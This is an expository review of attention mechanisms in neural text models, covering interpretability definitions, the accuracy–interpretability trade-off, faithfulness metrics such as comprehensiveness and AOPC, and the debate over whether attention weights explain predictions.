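# Attention variants meant to improve both accuracy and interpretability in text models

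## Attention, explanation and the accuracy trade-off

Attention is the part of a neural text model that sets how much each word contributes to a computation. The model computes a number for every word, turns those numbers into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the words' vectors. Attention was first developed for machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded each source sentence as one fixed-length vector, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected was a bottleneck. The model in their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead searched the source sentence for the relevant parts each time it produced a word. They reported English-to-French translation on a par with the best phrase-based system of the time, and weights that matched their intuition about how source and translated words corresponded.

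Researchers have long hoped that attention would improve both accuracy and interpretability, but doubts about interpretability came early. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of fast-align, a conventional word-alignment program, and found that the weights can match neither fast-align's alignments nor human intuition. Researchers have since proposed many modified forms of attention, often claiming that the weights become more faithful explanations while accuracy holds steady or rises. Whether such a claim can be right depends partly on what "interpretable" means, and partly on an older dispute over whether interpretable models have to be less accurate.

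### Inside a text classifier

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the standard design of a model that, for example, reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. A learned table first turns each word into a vector. An encoder then converts these vectors into context-dependent ones, h₁ to h_T, one for each of the T positions in the text. Their main encoder is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at the position of "boring" also carries information from the words around it.

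The attention layer compares each hᵢ with another vector, the query q, and so gives each position a raw number, its attention score sᵢ. Two formulas are common:

Additive: sᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Scaled dot product: sᵢ = hᵢ · q / √m

Training sets v, W₁ and W₂, and m is the length of the vectors. In question answering, q encodes the question. A sentiment classifier has no second text, so q is a learned vector or drops out of the formula. A normaliser, usually the function softmax, then turns the scores into attention weights αᵢ:

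αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer multiplies each vector hᵢ, called a value vector in this role, by its weight αᵢ and adds the results to get c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ. The output layer then computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another learned vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the review is "boring predictable film" and the three words score 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.82 and 0.61, which add up to 5.15. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three leaves the weights unchanged, and a lead of 0.4 always makes one weight about 1.5 times the other. An exponential is never zero, so every word gets some weight. Even "film", which has little to do with the verdict, gets 12 per cent.

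In the last step, θ · c splits into one term per word, αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ), because the sum is linear. If the second factor, again with invented numbers, is −2 for "boring", −1 for "predictable" and +0.5 for "film", the terms are −1.06, −0.35 and +0.06. They add up to −1.35, and applying σ gives a probability of 0.21 that the review is positive. A heatmap of attention weights shows only the first factor, so a word with a large weight and a second factor near zero would stand out on the heatmap but contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

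### What changes in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives every position a query, a key and a value vector of its own. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the key length dₖ. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) explains that without the divisor, long vectors would produce large scores and push softmax into a region where gradients are tiny, which would slow training. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, then concatenates their outputs and mixes them with a linear projection. Later layers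 repeat the process on the result.

Attention weights are harder to read as explanations in a transformer than in the small classifier, which has one weight per word, one step away from the prediction. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets of weights for every position, and the heads in the seventh layer average vectors that six earlier layers have already mixed. Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, observes that attention in recurrent models generally sits just before the last layer, so training pushes the weights towards whatever contributes to the final prediction. For transformers, he points to attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices together and displays the product. Other researchers drop the single score per word and study attention edges, the individual connections through which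 a head moves information from one position to another.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers often treat attention weights as an explanation that comes with the model. In their review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) class attention as a "joint" method, which is trained along with the classifier, rather than a post-hoc method, which is applied to a finished model. Treating the weights as an explanation assumes that the most attended word contributed most, an assumption Jain and Wallace disputed in 2019.

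Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reasons sensible, and wrongly assumes the model used them.

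Testing whether people work better with the explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, yet no heatmap would reflect anything the model did. Human ratings and human-annotated evidence therefore measure only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, as some do with attention models, that claim needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They expect every explanation to fail somewhere because it simplifies the computation it describes, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no.

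Papers on attention variants use "interpretability" in at least three senses. The first is word-level explanation, where attention weights, or scores derived from them, rank the input words by how much the model relied on them, and the test is whether that ranking is faithful. The second is plausibility, which means that the highlighted words match the ones people would pick, though some papers call this explanation quality. The third and newest applies to language models, where researchers look for a circuit, a small set of heads, edges or other components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. A circuit of twenty heads can help someone studying the model's mechanism without showing a reader which words in a review most influenced its classification.

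Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count a model as interpretable by design only if its interpretable parts are used in computing the output, so that modifying them changes it. This criterion separates such models from post-hoc tools, but it is easy to meet. Ordinary softmax attention weights meet it, even though their faithfulness is disputed.

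### Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

A well-known chart in the 2016 call for proposals for the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, depicts the belief that understandable models predict less well. In the essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin (2018) objected that the chart had no data behind it and no scale on either axis. She called it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious.

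One line of set theory settles part of it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, decline to define interpretability and model the demand for it instead. Let H be the class of all models that a training procedure may choose from, and let H_I be the subset that someone judges interpretable. Every member of H_I also belongs to H, so

lowest training error in H ≤ lowest training error in H_I

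The restricted class can never do better than H in this comparison, but it does equally well whenever one of the best models in H is interpretable. The same inequality holds for the lowest error each class could achieve on new text.

Training, however, picks a model from a finite sample, and the model's error on new text is its training error plus a generalisation gap. A smaller class of models has less room to fit accidents of the sample. Suppose the unrestricted model gets 2 per cent of its training texts wrong and its error rises by 8 points on new ones, while the restricted model gets 4 per cent wrong and its error rises by 5. The restricted model has the lower error on new text, 9 per cent against 10. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary regularisation. The advantage shrinks with more data, because the bound on the gap that Dziugaite and colleagues cite scales roughly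 with √(d/m), where d measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of training examples. A restriction on attention is therefore more likely to help a classifier trained on a few thousand reviews than a language model trained on billions of words.

The theorem should be applied to attention with care. It compares the best model in each class, but training a neural network is not guaranteed to find that model, and a restriction may make the search easier or much harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give a case from logic in which learning a short, readable formula is computationally infeasible (under a standard assumption in complexity theory), while learning a longer, more obscure formula that fits the same data is easy. Also, some attention variants are not restrictions. Adding a gate that can stay fully open enlarges the class, so the inequality now favours the variant, and a gain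 in accuracy may come only from the extra capacity.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not trade off. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best, after the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many equally good models. Because data are finite, this set is often large and varied, so it probably includes at least one interpretable model. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that such simpler models exist under certain assumptions. The argument does not provide a way to find an interpretable model, which Rudin concedes may be hard.

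Rudin's practical evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables. In a 2018 contest for explaining black boxes, run by the credit-scoring company FICO, interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the company's data. On records of New York's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team found errors in those records because it could read the models, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. Her best-known example is weaker evidence. Three rules about age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors, but as she says herself, no machine-learning algorithm produced COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if it were not secret.

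Rudin's own later work gives reason to doubt how much of this carries over to text. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces large Rashomon sets to noise, by which she means outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports one step of that account with its finding that, across 19 datasets, good models made up a larger share of the simpler model classes than of the complex ones. But Rudin does not count language and vision among these noisy problems. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and for such problems, she writes, the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent.

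That distinction seems too coarse for text classification. Jain and Wallace's plain attention classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 at telling business news from world news, but only 0.61 at finding reports of adverse drug reactions in tweets. A low score does not prove that the labels are noisy, but the two tasks are too different to group together. Rudin's argument applies better to the tweet task than to next-word prediction in a large language model.

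Other evidence suggests that interpretability can reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A single gap like this cannot refute the claim that trade-offs are avoidable, since the Rashomon set may contain a better interpretable model, but it does show that a competent attempt can fall short. For language models, Gao and colleagues report that designs with built-in transparency used to lose a great deal of expressive power and that recent ones stay competitive. They still list a drawback for every family of designs they cover, from slower training to what they call an "alignment tax" on models that must compute with human concepts.

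### What a joint improvement requires

If theory permits a loss, a tie or a gain in accuracy, researchers have to test each attention variant by experiment, and weak experiments are easy to produce. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. A comparison can also unfairly favor a new attention layer if the researcher leaves the ordinary layer badly tuned. Rudin recalls that machine-learning papers from early in her career had tables full of tiny gains, which she attributes to slightly different preprocessing for some methods or to repeated runs until the desired number came up.

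To show convincingly that a variant improves both accuracy and interpretability, a study needs to compare it with ordinary attention on the same data, with the same preprocessing and encoder, and put equal effort into tuning both. It also needs several runs from different random starts, because a gain of half a point means little if repeated runs of one model differ by a whole point. For language models, the training compute also has to match. Otherwise a longer training run can hide the lower accuracy, higher loss or extra compute that comes with making the model interpretable.

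Faithfulness needs to be measured separately, using the same test on both models. One such test is how far the predicted probability falls after deleting the highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or all the others (sufficiency). Kitada claims that training attention to resist small perturbations improves both prediction and interpretability, and his stated goal for interpretability is that different interpretation methods should give the same account of a prediction. Agreement between attention weights and gradients is a reasonable goal, and it is closer to faithfulness than a poll of readers would be, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what the model used.

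## How explanations from attention are tested

Researchers cannot check an attention heatmap directly, because nobody has a list of the words a trained model relied on. Instead, they either change something and measure the effect on the output, or compare the heatmap with other evidence about which words matter.

### Removing words

The most common tests delete words. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being negative, and its attention weights pick out two words, "boring" and "predictable". Without those two words the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those two words it is 0.82. Then

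comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone) = 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08

The probabilities are all for the class the model predicted from the full text. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a small fall in probability means the highlighted words are enough. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the two measures this way in *ERASER* and released them with a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label.

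Attention gives every word a weight, so testers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that annotators marked in that dataset, or delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the resulting drops. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They also score random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, a random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.33, so a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.08 would be good results there. A comprehensiveness of 0.55 would be less impressive on a dataset where deleting random words already causes large drops.

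A low comprehensiveness score does not prove that an explanation is wrong. If the review also contains "dull", removing "boring" may barely change the model's prediction, even though the model used both words.

A related test counts how many words have to go before the decision flips. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, mask words in order of importance and compute

fidelity = 1 − average of (words masked before the flip / words in the text)

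A 100-word review contributes 0.80 to the average if the model's prediction flips after 20 words are masked, and 0 if it never flips. This measure doesn't require a cut-off, but it penalises the explanation whenever the prediction doesn't change, even though keeping the same prediction may be correct.

### Other evidence about the heatmap

Rank correlation compares how two explanations of the same prediction rank the words. Attention is usually compared with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. Kendall's τ, one common measure, is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If attention ranks three words as "boring", "predictable", "film" and the gradient swaps the first two, τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

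Jain and Wallace used this kind of test in 2019. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) describe the reasoning behind it as the idea that two explanations would be unlikely to agree unless both were faithful. They object that this assumes each measure is already faithful. A low correlation counts against attention only if the gradient-based explanation is faithful, and a high one could come from a shared bias, such as a preference for words near the end of the text.

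Established explanation methods disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods' explanations of the same predictions had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each defines importance differently. For example, one method may measure the effect of deleting a word and another the effect of slightly changing its vector, and a model can be sensitive to one change but not the other.

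A more direct test is to change the attention weights while keeping the words the same. In the earlier example, "boring predictable film", swapping the weights of "boring" (0.53) and "film" (0.12) raises the probability of a positive review from 0.21 to 0.42. If the probability had barely changed, that assignment of weights could not have mattered much, and a heatmap of it would explain little. A large change shows that the weights affect the output, but not that the word shown at each position is responsible, because the encoder has already mixed neighbouring words into each vector.

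Researchers can also search for a very different set of attention weights that produces the same prediction. Finding one shows that the original heatmap is not the only one compatible with the output, which is a weaker result than showing that the original weights misrepresent the computation.

Overlap with human rationales tests plausibility. For explanations that select words, DeYoung and colleagues compute an F1 score over individual words. For graded weights, they measure how well ranking the words by weight puts the annotators' words first. The annotators do not fully agree with one another about the evidence. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the datasets where it was measured.

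This overlap can be high for reasons unrelated to the model. *Reading Why* (2026) includes a baseline that ranks the words from last to first without using a model. Annotators had highlighted 59 per cent of the baseline's top-ranked words, compared with 42 to 55 per cent for attention rollout in the three models tested. A paper that reports overlap without such a baseline shows very little, even about plausibility.

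For language models, researchers often count the components in a circuit. They switch off heads or attention edges, usually by replacing each one's output with an average or with its output on a different text, and keep the smallest set they find that preserves most of the behaviour. A smaller circuit is less work to study, but the count depends on how much behaviour the circuit has to preserve, what replaces the missing parts and how thorough the search was. Twenty heads that preserve 90 per cent of a behaviour are not clearly simpler than sixty that preserve 99 per cent. The count also doesn't show what the remaining components compute.

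### Deletion produces strange text

Deleting words creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Crothers and colleagues describe a classifier that gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1 per cent probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the probability to 71.7 per cent. Masking the unimportant words too raised it again, to 94.8 per cent when only "words" was left. That input contained almost no evidence, so the high probability must have come from how the model treats a row of masks.

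In one comparison of the model's internal representations of masked and intact texts, the masked ones moved further from the centre of the real data as more words were masked. A fall in the predicted probability may therefore mean that the masked words were evidence for the prediction, or only that the input no longer resembled real text. Replacing attention weights or switching off heads carries the same risk, because the later layers then receive vectors that did not occur in training.

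Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.) They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without those words. Based on the result, a wrapper around the classifier passed original texts through unchanged, gave the predicted label full confidence when the input was only the highlighted words, and gave that label no confidence when those words were missing.

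On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. The explanations of the original texts did not change, so the higher score did not mean they had improved. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper. The best score without it was 0.38, from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text.

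The designer of an attention layer can benefit from the same weakness without building such a wrapper. Any training change that makes a model's confidence collapse on text with missing words will raise its comprehensiveness score. This is most worrying when the training objective includes the metric itself or something close to it.

### Scores from two different models

Papers on attention variants typically compute comprehensiveness for the old model and the new one, then credit the one with the higher score with better explanations. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with a small example why this fails. Two models each add up four inputs, all equal to 1, with these coefficients:

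Model A: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4

Model B: 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2

Models A and B both output 1.0, and their coefficients explain that output perfectly. Removing model A's inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages 0.75. For model B, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Model B scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

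A sparse attention variant that leads the model to rely on fewer words should score better on comprehensiveness even if its weights are no more faithful than before. Relying on few words may be good, but Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

Comprehensiveness scores also depend on how a model combines words. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, but if the model needs both, deleting one has as much effect as deleting both. In a second pair of toy models, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach was 0.60 for the model that needed only one of the words and 0.925 for the model that needed both. In real classifiers trained on the same dataset, this upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

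Crothers and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they used one explanation method to compare BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used transformer encoders. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | F1 score, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Texts whose label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
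| News-site comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, where the task is to spot toxic ones, BERT and RoBERTa are equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. This does not show that BERT is more interpretable, because about 91 per cent of the comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its label on 86 per cent of the texts however many words were deleted, which looks more like robustness than a bad explanation.

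Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC scores across models, including work on self-explaining architectures and on training for robustness. They propose to rescale each score by the range that is possible for that model and that text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the example with four inputs, the possible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for model A and 0.35 to 0.90 for model B. After rescaling, both models score 1, as they should. In experiments with twelve language models on five datasets, the rescaling changed which models ranked as most faithful.

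Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words could be deleted, and a 12-word text has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. *Reading Why* makes a simpler correction of the same type. It divides the share of cases in which deleting the top-ranked word changes the answer by the share in which deleting at least one of the words on its own would change it.

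Rescaling removes one unfair advantage but leaves the masked texts just as strange. A higher raw score is therefore weak evidence that a new attention layer explains better, and a higher normalised score is moderate evidence at best.

### Making removal fair

One way to deal with strange inputs is to retrain the model on texts with the supposedly important words already removed. That requires a training run for every explanation method, and the result describes the retrained model rather than the one in use. Madsen and colleagues instead get the model used to missing words while they fine-tune it for the task. They leave half of each batch of texts intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all.

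They tested this on RoBERTa using 16 datasets, with five random seeds for each. Accuracy on intact text did not fall, and it rose on some tasks, which they attribute to a regularising effect. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic reasoning tasks. With every word masked, ordinary fine-tuned models were less accurate than always guessing the most common class, while the prepared models roughly matched that baseline. A statistical test of the models' internal representations also found that masked texts consistently resembled familiar inputs only in the prepared models.

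After training the model to handle masked words, Madsen and colleagues measured how much faster accuracy falls when they mask the words an explanation ranks as most important than when they mask words at random. They recompute the explanation after each round of masking because a word can become important once its synonym is masked. On a set of film-review sentences, ranking words by the size of the gradient achieved 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Masking one word at a time and recording the size of the change in the model's output achieved 55 per cent. One popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the word's vector and keeps the sign, scored −12 per cent, which is worse than chance.

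Attention was not among the nine measures they scored, so these results do not show how faithful attention weights are. Fine-tuning both the old model and the new one in this way could still make studies of attention variants fairer, but it would not give the two models the same range of possible scores or stop every kind of gaming. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a set of metrics that rely on a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. An explanation could get the best possible score on EVAL-X by encoding the label, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

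Another fix addresses how much text the test keeps. Some recent metrics for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score and blank out the rest. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a method that assigns high scores keeps more words and so changes the output less. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. As expected, the random scores did better on the sufficiency measure, 0.132 to 0.052 (higher is better here).

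Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores in a text to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a set target. Scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, so a target of 0.60 requires α = 0.5, which turns them into 0.9 and 0.3. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison at targets from 5 to 95 per cent.

After the correction, attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both language models that Huang and Chan tested, Llama and Mistral. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.493 against 0.427 in one model and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other. On comprehensiveness, attention was no better than chance, scoring 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. Most of the other methods generally beat random scores only when the target was above 50 per cent. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context to do the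 task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

Their own explanation method ranked first on comprehensiveness in both models. They acknowledge that its design suits this kind of metric and may be less suited to tests that delete whole words. The correction also allows fair comparison only between explanations of the same model, not between architectures.

### Whether highlights help people

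A user study can show whether attention weights are worth displaying, but it cannot settle how a model works, since Jacovi and Goldberg showed that useful highlights need not be faithful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer with an F1 score of 0.97 on this task supplied a suggested label and its probability. Three of the four conditions also included attention highlights, shown as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words.

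On average, the experts rated the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Their average ratings for the highlighted words were around 3 at best and often closer to 2. Bars were rated lowest, although they show the weights most precisely. The experts rated their own performance highest and their frustration lowest with no highlights at all, and their mental effort lowest with background colour.

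These results are opinions from five people, and the workload scores varied widely. Carvallo and colleagues did not measure whether highlights made the labels more accurate. The heatmap was crude, an average over all the attention heads in the last layer, and it could add little because the suggested label was nearly always right. The study is a reason to doubt that raw transformer attention helps experts, but it is weak evidence about variants designed to be easier to read.

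A stricter user study tests whether people predict the model's output better with the explanation than without it. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replace the people with a second model. They extract importance maps from a trained translation system, feed them into the attention layers of a smaller untrained one, and measure how much its translations improve. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, attention maps were among the three most helpful kinds, ahead of most gradient methods.

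That result favours attention more than it should. The maps depend on the finished translation, which the smaller model is supposed to produce, so they can reveal part of the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank the methods. They also found that the most helpful maps were those a transformer could most easily learn to reproduce, and attention maps were the easiest.

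## Why ordinary attention weights can mislead

In 2019 two research groups tested whether the words with the largest attention weights are the ones a text classifier relied on, and both found that they often are not. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both expectations on seven binary classification tasks, from film reviews to hospital discharge notes, and on question answering and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

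With a recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed, was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

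Correlations with gradients were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, with a simple feed-forward encoder, which processes each word separately. This encoder classified texts about as accurately as the recurrent model but was much worse at question answering. The contrast weakens the objection that long texts could lower any rank correlation because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to random. That effect should have lowered the simple encoder's correlations too.

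To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability stayed at 0.01. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are nearly decisive.

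### Removing weights one by one

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder's processing and checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. Their classifiers, which had five or ten classes, sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

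Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights are somewhat informative. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. The model tested attends to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, so the largest weight was often a big share of the total.

Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights, largest first, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this, ordering the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each one. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many predictions did not change until most of the weights had been removed, even in models that attended to hundreds of words.

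As in Jain and Wallace's tests, simpler encoders helped. Predictions changed sooner when the encoder was convolutional and mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and much sooner with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. The accuracy of the models that attend directly to words, in per cent, shows the interpretability cost:

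| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

Dropping the recurrent encoder altogether cost between 3.2 and 6.4 points. Replacing it with the convolutional one cost between 0.9 and 2.4.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with trained parameters that must work for every text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output and was almost certain to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued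 that attention might offer one valid explanation among several.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another, so they dropped both from the later tests. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the ordinary model from eight different random starts. The weights varied a lot from run to run on diabetes notes without the diagnosis, so an alternative heatmap for those notes is less surprising.

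For a fairer search, they trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights away. They measured the distance between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. On each of the four remaining datasets, they found such a model with an average distance of 0.41 to 0.51 and an F1 score within 0.01 of the original's. A single, consistent model can therefore predict just as well with quite different weights, although Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how easy this is.

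Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention came from transferring the weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. These are its F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
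| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights helped the simple model more than the simple model's own learned weights did, so they must contain real information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were mostly unhelpful. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's weights point to informative words. On film reviews, the adversary used in this test had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's, but its weights helped the simple model less than equal weights did.

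The transfer test also measures usefulness more than faithfulness, because the words that help a second model predict the label may not be the ones the first model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, but that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious.

### Whether the task needs attention

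Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that the dispute relied too heavily on tasks that classify a single text. Training with equal attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points on four such tasks, but from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. When the task was translating image captions, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.3 to 20.9.

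Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights are interpretable in tasks such as natural language inference and translation, but do not reflect the model's reasoning in single-text tasks. They explain the difference by treating attention over a single text as a gate. In a review classifier, each word's score depends on that word's own vector and on fixed learned parameters, so attention only scales each vector up or down. In natural language inference the score also depends on the other sentence, and in translation it depends on the output so far.

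The drop to 33.9 per cent on SNLI shows that the model depends on its attention weights, but not that those weights are easy to interpret. The model's classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second sentence completely, and accuracy falls to about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Attention is just as necessary in question answering, yet Jain and Wallace found that its correlations with gradients there were only 0.17 to 0.30.

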